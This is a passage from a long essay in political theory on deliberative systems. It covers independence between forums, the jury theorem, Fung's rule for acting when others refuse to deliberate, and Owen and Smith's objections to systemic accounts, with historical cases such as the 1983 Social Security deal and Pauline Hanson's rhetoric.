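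Adding forums would help when findings are poorly transmitted, but not when the forums share a blind spot. Ten independent forums whose findings each arrive 70 per cent of the time would fail in only 0.4 per cent of cases, while ten forums with the same faulty map would still fail at least 20 per cent of the time. Several AI models can have the same problem if they share errors. It matters much more that the forums make different mistakes than that there are many of them.

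The routes to the decision-makers also need to be separate. Suppose the three forums always deliver their findings to the mayor's office, but 30 per cent of the time the mayor ignores them all. At least one forum finds the objection in 93.6 per cent of cases, and the mayor listens in 70 per cent of those, so the system fails 34.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.936 × 0.7). The failure rate in the table was lower, at 19.5 per cent, because each finding had its own 70 per cent chance of arriving.

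Loose coupling also lets the mayor reject objections, which is necessary because some will be false alarms. If each of the three forums also independently raises a baseless objection to 20 per cent of sound plans, 48.8 per cent of those plans will face at least one (1 − 0.8³). The benefit of having several forums depends heavily on what Neblo and White call discernment, the ability to tell which inputs deserve attention.

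### The jury theorem and models of divided inquiry

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic result on combining judgements in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with one right answer and one wrong one, each has the same chance of being right, and their errors are independent. If that chance is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 64.8 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. If each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, the result reverses, and the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

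Like the invented example, the theorem assumes independence, but it concerns a majority vote. If the city acted only when at least two of the three forums raised the objection, it would miss the objection in 35.2 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent when one forum is enough. One forum can be enough because an objection comes with reasons, and the city's engineers can check whether the wall would flood the next district, however many forums have said so. Deliberation has this advantage over counting votes only if someone is able and willing to check.

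*Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, draws the opposite lesson from Condorcet. It argues that independence is the key to a right answer, so members of a citizens' jury should hear balanced evidence but not be encouraged to talk to each other, because they might magnify the same bad argument. This is a real danger, but discussion can also make each member more likely to be right. If discussion raised three jurors from 60 to 70 per cent accuracy but made them always agree, they would be right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent for a majority vote without discussion. With 101 jurors, the same change would make the result worse, since the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time if they voted separately. A system of forums can have both discussion within each forum and some independence between them.

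Goodin gives a reason to want that independence. *Problems with Deliberative and Allotted Decision-Making* (2012) quotes his warning that conversations "can easily be path dependent", because early remarks can set the direction of everything that follows. The post compares this to a Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends largely on the first few draws, and before the first draw every value is equally likely. Three urns would probably settle at different values, which would show that the results were due to chance. Someone who watched only one urn might think its final mixture meant something. Separate forums can similarly show when a conclusion depends on the course a conversation happened to take.

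The philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2007 paper "The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities" examines how much such groups should communicate. In Zollman's simulations, researchers choose between a familiar method with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each uses the method that currently looks better, shares the results with certain colleagues and updates their beliefs on the evidence they see. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results settled the question faster, but groups in which each researcher saw only two neighbours' results were more often right. With full communication, an early run of bad luck could persuade everyone to abandon the better method, and then nobody produced the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Someone usually kept trying the better method when the group had fewer links.

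Zollman later used stomach ulcers as a historical example. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. This supports loose coupling between forums, but only to a degree. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that sparse communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data and a small difference between the methods. Sparse communication is also slow, and in a case like Flint's water the delay itself does harm. The researchers in the model also report their results honestly and agree on what counts as success, which people in politics often don't.

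In another model, Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that impure motives can help divide scientific work. If all scientists chose the most promising approach, they might leave a good alternative unexplored, whereas some who wanted credit would take up the less crowded one. A newspaper that investigates a flood wall mainly to embarrass the mayor may help the city in a similar way, provided others can check its story.

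### Virtues that do not add up

When one forum finds the flaw in the flood wall, the whole city benefits, but each forum separately owes residents equal respect. If officials treat a resident with contempt at the town hall, a courteous interview with the newspaper does not make up for it. Adding a forum improves the chance that someone finds the objection, but lowers the chance that every forum treats the resident with respect. If each of three forums treats the resident respectfully 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three do so only 72.9 per cent of the time (0.9³).

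The case for adding forums together is therefore strongest for the epistemic function. Bächtiger and Beste likewise suggest that well-reasoned justification may matter most for deliberation's epistemic goals and respect for its ethical ones. Inclusion falls between the two, because one forum can partly make up for another's exclusions. People who cannot attend the residents' meeting, for example, may still write to the newspaper. But if some people lack the time, money or language to take part in any of the three forums, the forums share another blind spot.

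Shared reasons are also hard to assemble from separate conversations. Owen and Smith argue that people who reason together as equals can arrive at reasons none of them had at the start. A rural driver and a climate campaigner might work out the petrol rebate together if they met. If they gave evidence to different committees, an official might think of the same rebate, but neither would learn why the other could accept it.

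Some theories of deliberation imply that forums can hardly divide the work of deliberation between them. Hutton Ferris (2019), in *Civic Virtue in the Deliberative System*, calls their assumption the "unity of the deliberative virtues", meaning that inclusion, respect and the other virtues must all be present for any of them to be realised. If that were true, candour in a closed caucus would not be a deliberative virtue, even if a later debate supplied what the caucus lacked. Hutton Ferris replies that even face-to-face discussion falls short of this unity, because people bring different experiences, time runs out, and a speaker may have to alarm listeners a little before they will weigh a danger properly. This is a good reply to the claim that all the virtues must appear together, but it doesn't show that we can trade away every one of them.

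*A Sequential Analysis of Democratic Deliberation* (2012) considers whether some core virtues should never be compromised, whatever the context. Respect is the most plausible candidate, though only as a minimum that people owe each other in every forum. This minimum is closer to what Mansbridge and colleagues require, seeing other people as sources of their own reasons, than to politeness. Requiring politeness would rule out much of the protest and everyday talk that the systemic model was meant to include. The younger colleague's angry remark in the engineering department met the minimum, because she expected the head of department to understand it and change his mind.

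## In what sense the model is nonideal

People who call the systemic model nonideal can mean at least three things. They may see the system as a fallback in which institutions imitate the result of all citizens reasoning together, because citizens cannot actually do that. They may think the ideal has stayed the same but now applies to the whole system rather than to each part. Or they may think theory should start from existing institutions and build what is feasible into the ideal itself.

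A closed negotiation shows how these readings differ. In late 1982 Social Security, the American public pension system, was months from running out of money. A fifteen-member commission under the economist Alan Greenspan had agreed on the size of the shortfall but not on how to cover it. In January 1983 five of its members and four White House officials negotiated a deal in private. Pensioners would wait six months for their next cost-of-living increase, payroll taxes would rise sooner than planned, and better-off pensioners would pay tax on part of their benefits. The commission endorsed the deal by 12 votes to 3, and Congress held hearings, amended it and passed it that spring. Even if the deal shared the costs fairly, nine people had bargained in secret over a whole country's pensions.

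### The system as a fallback

On the fallback reading, the nine did well if they reached roughly the terms citizens would have reached by reasoning together as equals. The secrecy does not spoil the result, but the deal is still a substitute for that better process.

Goodin's sequence of caucus, debate, campaign and bargain fits this reading. Owen and Smith think it presupposes that citizens cannot realistically reason together, and they call it a "second best" response to that condition. The sequence requires only that decisions take account of the reasons a real discussion among citizens would have brought out.

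The 2012 essay by Mansbridge and colleagues fits less well, because its claim that no single forum is enough applies to any forum, "however ideally constituted". Even a country of perfectly patient and honest citizens would want courts to hear individual cases and scientists to measure the harm from smoke, so the system is not just a fallback that people would give up once they could hold a better meeting.

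"Nonideal" is a slightly misleading word for the model's central claim, which is about dividing the labour of deliberation. No country can hold a single conversation, however well its citizens behave, and Rawls allowed ideal theory to take account of permanent facts about human life. Dividing the labour may therefore belong to ideal theory. The clearly nonideal parts of the model, in Rawls's sense, are those about domination, entrenched partisanship and disruptive protest, which would hardly arise if everyone deliberated in good faith and on equal terms.

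### The same ideal, applied to the whole

Parkinson and Mansbridge present their book as a search for ways a divided system can still meet both deliberative and democratic norms. This is good evidence for the whole-system reading, on which the standards stay the same and only what they apply to changes. Thompson, whom Owen and Smith quote, puts this more exactly by saying that not every practice in a deliberative democracy has to be deliberative, but "every practice should at some point in time be deliberatively justified".

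By this test, it is not enough that the pension deal was fair. The talks were secret and left out nearly everyone, so other parts of the system had to supply publicity and inclusion. Congress supplied some of each, because witnesses could attack the terms and members could vote against them. The same terms would have failed the test if party leaders had pushed the deal through in an afternoon. Thompson's condition could also apply to the secrecy itself, which legislators might justify by debating in public when negotiators may meet in private.

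However, the open stage did not protect everyone the closed one had left out. Congress added a gradual rise in the retirement age from 65 to 67, which affected only people then about forty-five or younger. A public stage makes up for exclusion only if the people at risk take part or have someone to speak for them.

It is also doubtful that the ideal stayed the same. Hejny and Andersen (2016), in *Rethinking the Systemic Turn in Deliberative Democratic Theory*, argue that theorists loosened it as they moved from single forums to practice and then to systems. They quote the procedure Joshua Cohen described in 1989, whose participants regard themselves as bound by the results, rely only on reasons, have equal standing and equal potential influence, and aim at a consensus based on reasons. The 2012 essay does not require consensus, and it counts demonstrating and expressing as forms of talk.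 Some changes since 1989, such as the revised equality standard, corrected faults that would have mattered in a single forum too. But the wider definition of talk seems designed for systems, so the charge of loosening is more convincing there.

Hejny and Andersen trace the difficulty to Habermas. His theory of democracy relies on "subjectless forms of communication", which spread through a whole society and belong to nobody. He left it unclear whether public opinion is the sum of many well-conducted conversations or has some rationality of its own, and Hejny and Andersen think the systemic theorists inherited the problem.

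Some standards change their meaning when theorists apply them to a country rather than a person. A person is open-minded if a good argument could change their mind. The nearest equivalent for a country is that its decisions change when good reasons turn up, which can happen without anyone being open-minded if voters replace stubborn politicians. The 2012 essay avoids part of this problem by also judging each part of the system. The pure whole-system reading, which has no standard for the parts, is closer to Dryzek's earlier view that the test of the whole takes priority.

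### Feasibility inside the ideal

Thompson's institutional political theory works out principles for elections, legislatures and agencies from what each has to do, instead of describing a perfect discussion and measuring how far short of it they fall. Mark Warren's 2017 article "A Problem-Based Approach to Democratic Theory" starts from the problems that any democratic political system has to solve. Such a system must give the people affected enough power to be included, form a shared agenda and will, and make collective decisions. Warren treats voting, deliberating, protesting and other practices as means, each better suited to some of these problems than to others.

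Archon Fung, another co-author of the 2012 essay, states the role of feasibility most precisely in *Democratic Theory and Political Science* (2007). He says that a conception of democracy is in pragmatic equilibrium if the institutions it recommends realise its own values well, and better than any other feasible arrangement would, across a wide range of problems. Both conditions are needed. If negotiations failed nine times out of ten in public and eight times out of ten in secret, secrecy would be better but still would not work well.

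On this reading, the closed pension talks may not have departed from the ideal. The commission had failed to agree, the money was running out, and a small private group could make concessions that its members could not have offered in public. If no feasible arrangement would have served democratic values better, a sound theory would recommend this one for this kind of problem. But it is hard to judge what was feasible, because negotiators have an interest in saying that only secrecy would work, and they may have made openness harder themselves.

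Hammond objects to the wider tendency, shared by Warren and others, to treat deliberation as one element of a democratic system among several. For Hammond, deliberative democracy is mainly a political culture that resists domination, including domination hidden in ideas that people take for granted. The objection is a serious problem for a theory that starts from existing institutions, because hidden domination may have shaped both those institutions and people's sense of what is possible.

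The 2012 essay most supports the whole-system reading, combined with a rule for judging the parts. Its test of a good system does not become easier when circumstances are bad. The institutional reading is more useful for choosing between systems, none of which fully passes the test.

### Fung's rule for unfavourable circumstances

None of this settles what people may do when others refuse to deliberate. Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before the Revolution*, rejects two simple answers. One is to use only persuasion even when nobody else will listen. This does not make any decision more reasonable, and Fung compares it to unilateral disarmament. The other is for supporters of deliberation to behave like everyone else until society is just. They would then get no guidance from their ideal, and it is hard to see how society would ever come closer to it.

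Fung's alternative resembles the ethics of civil disobedience and has four principles. Fidelity means staying committed to deliberation and gradual reform, even if that requires putting up with some bad decisions. Charity means treating opponents as willing to deliberate until they show otherwise. Exhaustion means making reasonable efforts to persuade before trying anything else. Proportionality means that people may depart further from deliberative norms the more unequal the parties are and the more the powerful ones refuse to deliberate.

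| Circumstances | Fung's example | What the rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| People are willing to deliberate and roughly equal | Parents and teachers running a school in a wealthy neighbourhood | Persuasion only, even after poor decisions |
| People are willing but unequal | Oregon's public meetings on health priorities | Measures that offset the inequality, such as targeted recruitment or letting the weaker side set the agenda |
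| The powerful are unwilling, but pressure could change this | Low-paid workers at Harvard University | Publicity and political pressure, then civil disobedience if milder means fail |
| There is no feasible way to establish deliberation | International bodies governing trade and finance | Anything that ordinary political ethics allows |

Much inequality can remain even when everyone means well, as it did in the Oregon meetings that were part of revising the state's ranking of treatments. In 1990, 1,003 people attended 46 meetings about extending medical cover to poor residents. Seventy per cent worked in health or mental health care, and only 9.4 per cent had no medical insurance. The organisers could have chosen participants at random or recruited more of the uninsured. Fung thinks the organisers would probably have agreed to do this if asked, so more forceful action was not justified.

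A harder case was the 2001 sit-in at Harvard, where students and workers occupied administrative offices for 21 days to demand a minimum wage of $10.25 an hour. The university's president, Neil Rudenstine, replied that coercion had no place in a community based on discussion. Fung accepts this reasoning but denies its premise, because managers and the labour market, not inclusive discussion, set wages at Harvard. An earlier committee of three administrators and five professors had heard testimony from workers and students but included none as members, and it had found the university's pay fair and competitive. The protesters also said they had held dozens of meetings with administrators who would not put a living wage on the agenda. After the sit-in, the university appointed a new committee of nineteen, including four students and three union members, which found that pay and contracting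 practices for the lowest-paid workers fell short of the university's own goal of being a good employer.

Fung admits that the protesters mainly wanted higher wages, and says only that some coercion was "likely necessary" to get a fair discussion. We don't know what further persuasion would have achieved. But the case shows that the rule requires evidence that the other side refused to discuss the question, not just that they disagreed after discussing it.

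The rule therefore forbids activists to coerce people who are willing to deliberate with them as equals, even when those people decide badly. Activists may not skip persuasion because they expect it to fail, or use more pressure than the refusal warrants. As long as deliberation is possible, they must also aim to bring it about. One form of pressure Fung allows is releasing the proceedings of a closed committee whose members claim to be deliberating but will not consider certain positions. A pensioners' group shut out of the 1983 talks would have had to ask for a hearing before leaking anything and, if refused, consider whether a leak would open up the discussion or end it.

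The rule's weakness is that people apply it to their own conduct. Fung describes the weighing of harms and benefits as an internal calculation that outsiders will often call hypocrisy, and people who feel strongly about a cause easily mistake disagreement for bad faith. The rule also differs from the test of the whole system, which is based on effects. Pauline Hanson's racial stereotyping may have made Australian debate more explicit, but Fung's rule would not have allowed it, because she was not trying to make debate fairer.

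### One departure can warrant another

Habermas's phrase "ideal speech situation" comes from his general account of truth. In *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation*, Estlund notes that Habermas's separate account of ideal practical deliberation is more relevant to politics, though the two are close enough to discuss together. Estlund's book *Democratic Authority* (2008) argues that real politics need not copy either. His overview of the book, *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), proposes starting from an ideal discussion, finding where actual discussion diverges from it, and then remedying or offsetting the damage this does to people's chance of judging well.

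The offsetting step may itself break a rule of the ideal discussion, which makes it an instance of the problem of the second best. If money or power has already distorted a debate, politeness from everyone else may preserve the distortion. Estlund therefore allows sharper and more disruptive conduct in informal politics than in formal settings, as long as it counteracts something already interfering with the exchange of reasons.

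Suppose a radio station gives each side of a referendum ten minutes, and one side then buys another forty, so listeners hear fifty minutes from that side and ten from the other. Opponents could restore the balance by drowning out forty of the fifty minutes, or the station could give them forty minutes free. Both responses produce equal time but break the rule of treating all speakers alike. The free airtime is usually the better remedy because it leaves listeners with a hundred minutes of argument instead of twenty. If the station refuses, the case for disruption depends on whether the bought time contained new reasons or mostly repetition.

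Estlund and Fung would both permit some disruption. Estlund asks whether it offsets a particular distortion, while Fung also asks who refused to deliberate and what the disrupters tried first. Fung's added conditions are useful because each side in a quarrel can describe its latest move as a response to the other's, and having to try persuasion first gives both sides some reason to stop.

### Forum, system and polity

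People need a way to assess the whole system to know whether a departure helped, and Dryzek argues that Mansbridge and colleagues do not provide one. He must also answer Owen and Smith's objection that a system might pass the test without containing any deliberation. He replies that theorists need three views of democracy at once: the forum, the system and the polity. He uses "polity" to mean people whose shared norms regulate their dealings with one another, and he calls these norms integrative. Some concern procedure, such as whether people settle disputes by argument or by violence, and others concern substance, such as which options people regard as acceptable.

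Few forums are good at both justifying positions and reflecting on them, so forums need the system. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, established in 2009, separates these tasks. Campaigners argue for and against a proposed law, a citizens' jury examines their arguments, and every voter receives the jury's evaluation before the referendum. Dryzek prefers this order to the common one, in which a mini-public reports before politicians debate, because the common order leaves no one to reflect on the politicians' arguments before the decision.

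The system needs the polity because every part of the system can follow the accepted rules even when those rules are flawed. Mansbridge and colleagues hoped that partisan media would expose each other's falsehoods. Dryzek's counterexample is the campaigns to deny that smoking causes cancer and that fossil fuels change the climate. Their backers only had to keep the argument going, not win it, and journalists who believed that fairness meant giving time to both sides helped them. More debate made the problem worse, and the remedy was for people to reconsider what balance in reporting should mean.

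The polity in turn needs forums and systems, since nobody can design its norms directly. People can set up a citizens' jury fairly easily and reform the links between institutions with more difficulty. The arguments that follow may change the norms. Dryzek's best example is Scotland's independence referendum in 2014. Turnout was 85 per cent, against the usual 55 to 60 per cent at general elections, and people argued at work, online and in bars about what kind of country Scotland should be.

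This answers the charge that the systemic approach excuses too much, because an analyst can ask what insults and half-truths did to the shared norms. But a measure is still missing, since Dryzek asks for "competent, critical, inclusive, and egalitarian" communication about those norms, and two analysts could easily disagree about how much of it a country has. He considers the return of free-market ideas and austerity after the 2008 financial crisis a sign of deliberative ill health, although legislatures had questioned bankers and journalists had become more critical. Someone persuaded by the case for austerity would say that those ideas had survived the criticism.

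### How a system reflects

Goodin describes reflection as individuals considering other people's interests in their own minds. Dryzek thinks it can also be a social process, in which a group works through the positions it holds and keeps those it can defend in public. A change of opinion doesn't prove that this has happened, since people may have given in to pressure. Simon Niemeyer, whose work Dryzek describes, instead measures whether people who share values and beliefs also share policy preferences. In mini-publics this connection is often weak at the start and stronger at the end, which suggests that the participants have worked out what their values imply.

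A country can do something similar over decades. When the British health minister Iain Macleod accepted in 1954 that smoking was linked to lung cancer, the evidence was about smokers, and the obvious question was whether adults should be free to take the risk. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking Japanese women had higher rates of lung cancer if their husbands smoked. By 2006 members of Parliament were also asking whether pubs should be allowed to expose their staff to other people's smoke. Researchers had supplied the facts, campaigners had applied them to the workplace, and Parliament had the authority to act. None of them had the full standard for judging the question in 1954, and part of that standard emerged during the process.

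There may have been a fact in 1954 about what perfectly informed citizens would have decided, but no institution knew it, so none could imitate it. The system is a model of reflection because its parts revised one another's views over time without any having the complete answer. The commitment to deliberation is also open to revision. Fung treats it as a belief that evidence could refute, so if expert managers turned out to run schools more fairly and effectively than parents and teachers deliberating together, supporters of deliberation should give it up for schools.

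## Whether a system can be deliberative when its citizens do not deliberate

If expert managers could take over the schools because they ran them better, citizens might hand over many other decisions for the same reason. At some point the country would stop being a deliberative democracy, however well its institutions reasoned. Owen and Smith argue that we cannot locate that point using the leading accounts of deliberative systems. They raise four objections, some much easier to answer than others.

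### Citizens who only vote

Their most general objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Political arrangements are legitimate only if citizens justify them to one another in deliberation that really takes place.
2. A test of the whole system asks whether the qualities of deliberation appear somewhere in it.
3. They could all appear while only politicians, officials and experts deliberated.
4. So a system could pass the test and still lack what makes its decisions legitimate.

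Goodin's sequence illustrates the third premise, since citizens only vote in it. Another illustration is the discussion by Simone Chambers, one of Mansbridge's co-authors, in the 2012 book of how public opinion surveys could serve mass democracy. A health ministry might ask two thousand people about closing hospitals, publish every reason they gave and debate those reasons with care. Each person would still have answered alone, without having to reply to anyone else. Parkinson remarks in the same book that a deliberative system with a mostly passive public would be "ironic indeed". Scudder's *Deliberative Democracy, More than Deliberation* describes the systemic view as holding that a political system can be more deliberative than the sum of its parts. Owen and Smith worry about the case where citizens contribute no deliberation at all.

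One reply is that citizens can contribute claims and leave the deliberating to those who decide. Daniel Gaus, who defends a systemic account based on Habermas, holds that the claims people bring to the democratic process need not be impartial, well considered or even rational. He thinks the quality comes from an open and inclusive process whose participants try to reach understanding. This is right about many cases, including that of Flint, where residents did not need a well-argued position to report that their water was brown.

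But citizens also choose the decision-makers and judge whether the answers they get are good enough. Owen and Smith point out that people develop these abilities by deliberating, so a system that confines deliberation to the top may use up abilities it does nothing to replace. They also deny that having more perspectives to draw on is always better. A reform might add perspectives only by splitting the country into hostile camps. Gaus's reply therefore shows that many contributions can be undeliberative, but not that all of them can.

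### Reasons that people find together

A defender of Goodin's sequence could say that it takes account of the same reasons a discussion among citizens would have produced. Owen and Smith doubt this, because the new reasons people find by deliberating together depend on the process. They call this the difference between "we, together" and "we, all", and compare it to Rousseau's distinction between the general will, which aims at the common interest, and the will of all, which only adds up private interests. If they are right, nobody could derive those new reasons from what each person already thought, whether by collecting statements or by computation.

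The history of the term "sexual harassment" supports them. In 1974 Carmita Wood left an administrative job at Cornell University because of a professor's unwanted advances, and New York State refused her unemployment benefits, saying she had left for personal reasons. The next year she told her story to a group of women in Ithaca, who found that they had similar stories. They tried several names for the experience before settling on this one. The name let them describe what had looked like private misfortunes as a single kind of wrong, which they could ask employers and courts to stop.

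Systemic theorists can draw their best reply from the same history. The women worked this out in one small group, without the professor or anyone who took his side, and they might not have managed it otherwise. Public testimony, newspaper reports and lawsuits then spread the idea, and in 1986 the United States Supreme Court accepted that such harassment could violate civil rights law. A system therefore needs places where ordinary people reason together, but they don't all have to be in the same place. The objection still applies to Goodin's sequence, which has no such place for citizens, but Parkinson's includes one and largely avoids it.

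Owen and Smith also want citizens to deliberate because people are more likely to stand by their institutions if they can see themselves as equals reasoning together. Small scattered groups may not be enough for that, and how many people have to take part is partly an empirical question.

### More deliberation, less equally shared

Dryzek recommends building up the deliberative capacity of the system as a whole. Owen and Smith object that the total can rise while some people's share of it falls. They compare this to Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism, by adding up everyone's welfare, ignores that people are separate. A citizen who can no longer get a hearing gains nothing when others argue better, and she has less reason to regard herself as an equal author of the law.

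Mendonça, Veloso and colleagues, in *Deliberative ecologies*, describe something like this in the licensing of mines in Brazil. An application passes through many phases and forums, and people who live near the mine find it very hard to follow them all or to understand the project's full impact. Some participants may add forums for this reason. Suppose that villagers can take three days off work. They can attend three of four hearings but only three of twelve, while the company's lawyers attend every one.

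Dryzek can answer that he also requires inclusion, but he mainly means the inclusion of discourses. One eloquent lawyer could present the villagers' discourse at all twelve hearings without making any villager better able to take part. This objection applies less to Mansbridge and colleagues, because their democratic function requires inclusion on equal terms, but they do not say how much quality a system should give up for equality. Owen and Smith would give equality priority unless there is a good case against doing so.

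The objection applies directly to the political theorist Jonathan Kuyper's defence of the systemic turn. Critics of deliberative democracy had argued that modern politics is too complex, and citizens too ignorant, partisan or apathetic, for deliberation to work. In *Review – Democratic Deliberation in the Modern World* (2013), Kuyper replied that a system can break complexity into manageable pieces. He later added that experts and citizens can check each other, that partisans and even ignorant people can provoke others to deliberate, and that citizens can ignore some issues while deliberating about others. In his view, the deliberative ideal stays relevant as long as the overall level of deliberation goes up.

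Paul Gunn, who had edited the critics' book, still doubted that deliberative democracy was feasible or desirable, and he and Kuyper debated it in *Critical Review*. Kuyper concluded that deliberative democrats had been ambivalent about both their ends and their means. He distinguished two ways of understanding each and argued that a systemic view could combine them.

Kuyper's point about apathy is sensible, since nobody can follow everything. But the overall level of discussion doesn't show who is following what. If 30 per cent of citizens discuss each of ten issues, everyone might be discussing three of them, or the same 30 per cent might be discussing all ten while the rest discuss none. The overall level is the same, but in the second case most people have left politics to a minority. Gunn's doubts about feasibility matter here too, because experts and citizens can check each other only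 if the citizens know enough to notice a mistake.

### Useful speech that wrongs its targets

Pauline Hanson told the Australian parliament in September 1996 that the country was "in danger of being swamped by Asians". She also attacked government assistance to Aboriginal people. Dryzek argues that one cannot tell from a speaker's intentions how rhetoric affects a system, and he does not claim that Hanson meant to improve the debate. He makes the same argument about the sectarian rhetoric that preceded Northern Ireland's Good Friday Agreement in 1998.

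This is part of his general view of rhetoric. Dryzek prefers bridging rhetoric, which reaches people unlike the speaker, to bonding rhetoric, which rallies people who already agree. But he thinks this preference sometimes misleads, so he would rather judge a piece of rhetoric by whether it helps the deliberative system work.

There is some evidence that Hanson's did. That October both main parties in the House of Representatives supported a motion reaffirming racial tolerance, which spelled out a commitment that members had been able to take for granted. But Dryzek says only that discourses took shape in a way that "could have allowed" people to engage with them, and he admits that the exchanges that followed were not always salutary. In June 1998 Hanson's party won nearly 23 per cent of the vote in Queensland's state election. That might mean that she had given a voice to people whom the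 other parties ignored, that her stereotypes had spread, or quite possibly both.

Owen and Smith accept that rhetoric like Hanson's can be a useful symptom, because it reveals that some people feel shut out. Dryzek needs the stronger claim that the rhetoric itself improved the system. Even if it did, Owen and Smith object on moral grounds. Deliberation requires people to treat one another as free and equal, and racist speech undermines its targets' standing as equals. Accepting the speech for the sake of a clearer debate uses Asian and Aboriginal Australians, who bore the harm, as a means to other people's deliberation.

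A systemic theorist could reply that describing an act's effects does not justify the act. Historians can record that a disaster led to better safety laws without approving of the disaster, and Dryzek could likewise record what Hanson's speeches brought about without excusing them. I think this reply works, but a test that only records effects gives people no guidance on how to speak or which speech to oppose. The 2012 rule avoids some of this difficulty because it also requires judging the parts.

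### Protest and the charge of functionalism

Mansbridge and colleagues face a similar problem with disruptive protest. They count it in the system's favour if it brings in a long-ignored opinion or better information, but these conditions are hard to apply. In August 2009 Tea Party activists shouted at members of Congress in public meetings on health reform, and one activist's memo advised supporters to spread out in the hall and interrupt early. A *New York Times* and CBS poll in April 2010 found that Tea Party supporters were wealthier and better educated than other Americans. They don't look like a group politicians had long ignored, although many felt that neither party had listened to them about public spending.

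Occupy Wall Street, a left-wing movement against economic inequality, set up camp in a New York park in September 2011. Politico found that the number of news items using the phrase "income inequality" rose from about 90 per week before the camp to almost 500 per week some weeks later. The protest clearly drew attention to inequality, but the count does not measure whether people became better informed or whether the protest discouraged anyone from speaking.

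An inventive analyst could argue that either protest was good for the deliberative system. If the shouting silenced a politician, the analyst could say it gave angry people a voice, and if it provoked a backlash, that it stirred the other side into debate. Mansbridge and colleagues themselves warn against this old-style functionalism. Analysts who use it can find a benefit whatever happens, so it gives them no way to distinguish a good system from a bad one.

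Owen and Smith add that even if the protest had a real benefit, its defender has to show that it did better than a more deliberative act would have done. The people who shouted in 2009 could have asked hostile questions instead, as many others did at the same meetings. So an analyst should compare the shouting with asking questions as well as with staying silent.

*Interruptive Protests in Dysfunctional Deliberative Systems* is more specific about the benefit. Drawing on protest movements in the Philippines and Puerto Rico after record-breaking hurricanes, it argues that interruptive protest can redistribute voice and visibility, attention, and deliberative agency, which is roughly people's power to take part in the argument. Researchers can check whether survivors appeared in the news, whether officials responded, and whether survivors had any part in later decisions. A protest can fail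 on all three counts, so the argument does not treat every protest as beneficial. It applies only to systems that were already working badly, which brings it close to Fung's rule for unfavourable circumstances.

The trouble may start with the word "system". *What is a deliberative system?* (Bevir and Chan, 2023) identifies two incompatible ideas of a system implicit in the literature. On the functionalist idea, a deliberative system sustains itself and has its own goals, regardless of what anyone intends. On the interpretive idea, it is the product of what the participants believe and do. A functionalist would count the shouting in 2009 as part of the system if it served the system's goals, while an interpretivist would have to ask what the protesters and politicians thought they were doing.

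The interpretive idea seems the safer of the two, because nobody has shown that a democracy has goals apart from those of the people in it. On this view, the epistemic, ethical and democratic functions are things people want their institutions to do, and theorists have to argue for them. Unintended benefits, such as partisan newspapers correcting each other's mistakes for profit, are harder to explain this way. But one can describe such a benefit without supposing that the system aimed at it.

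### A minimum, a justification and a veto

Owen and Smith suggest that every part of a deliberative system should meet a deliberative minimum, except in circumstances like those Fung describes. Mutual respect is again the obvious candidate. They also show why an average level of respect is not enough. Suppose nine people in ten belong to a majority, and everyone gets a respectful hearing 70 per cent of the time. If the figure rises to 80 per cent for the majority and falls to 40 per cent for the minority, the average rises to 76 per cent even though the minority is now treated with contempt.

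It is hard to set a minimum standard of respect. Owen and Graham Smith think that any standard the Tea Party's rhetoric could meet would be negligible, and a stricter one would exclude much of what the systemic turn was meant to include. William Smith counts only action that embodies deliberative norms as part of the system. Other action may still affect the system from outside, so one can welcome the effects of a protest without calling it deliberation.

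Toby Rollo makes the opposite objection, that the systemic approach already favours speech too much and so leaves out people who act politically without speaking, including some disabled citizens and Indigenous people who refuse to deliberate. A minimum that required people to give reasons aloud would make this worse. In March 1990 about sixty disabled activists left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the US Capitol to demand the Americans with Disabilities Act. They made their point by climbing and denied nobody's equal standing. A minimum that forbids treating people as inferiors would allow the crawl and rule out Hanson's stereotypes, which seems right, though it would leave many hard cases in between.

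Another remedy is Thompson's condition that people must at some point deliberate to justify undeliberative practices. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* already allowed bargaining between groups, and even secret operations, on this condition. Owen and Smith object that such meta-deliberation is rare, as Dryzek concedes, so it cannot cover everyday speech. They also object that participants who consider only the system's total capacity will overlook the same people again.

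The complaint about rarity is a little too strong, because legislatures sometimes debate the rules for ordinary speech without a constitutional crisis. Since 1995 Australian law has made it unlawful, with some exceptions, to offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate people in public because of their race. In March 2017 the Senate voted 31 to 28 against narrowing the law. Hanson was by then a senator, and people whom her party had attacked were among those who campaigned to keep the law. However, such a debate can justify only a rule about what people may say, since a parliament does not endorse what its members say by letting them speak freely.

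Owen and Smith propose protecting people whom a total would overlook by giving them some power over the arrangement itself. If a reform would improve deliberation overall but leave certain citizens less able to take part, those citizens might have a qualified veto, a right to block the reform unless it meets some further condition. The Brazilian villagers could then block additional hearings until the company paid for their lost wages.

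Northern Ireland shows how such a veto can go wrong. Its "petition of concern" lets thirty members of the Assembly require a measure to win support from both unionists and nationalists. This was meant to stop one community from dominating the other. In November 2015 the Assembly voted by 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but the Democratic Unionist Party, then the largest party, used a petition to block it. A veto for disadvantaged citizens would need someone to decide who is disadvantaged, and a powerful group may be best placed to claim that status. The veto would also tend to preserve existing arrangements, which may be unequal. Owen and Smith's version is narrower than the Assembly's because it covers only changes in people's ability to deliberate, but they leave the details open.

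All three still require judgement, but the minimum seems the most useful for assessing a particular act, while meta-deliberation and the veto suit lasting rules and institutions.

### What citizens have to be able to do

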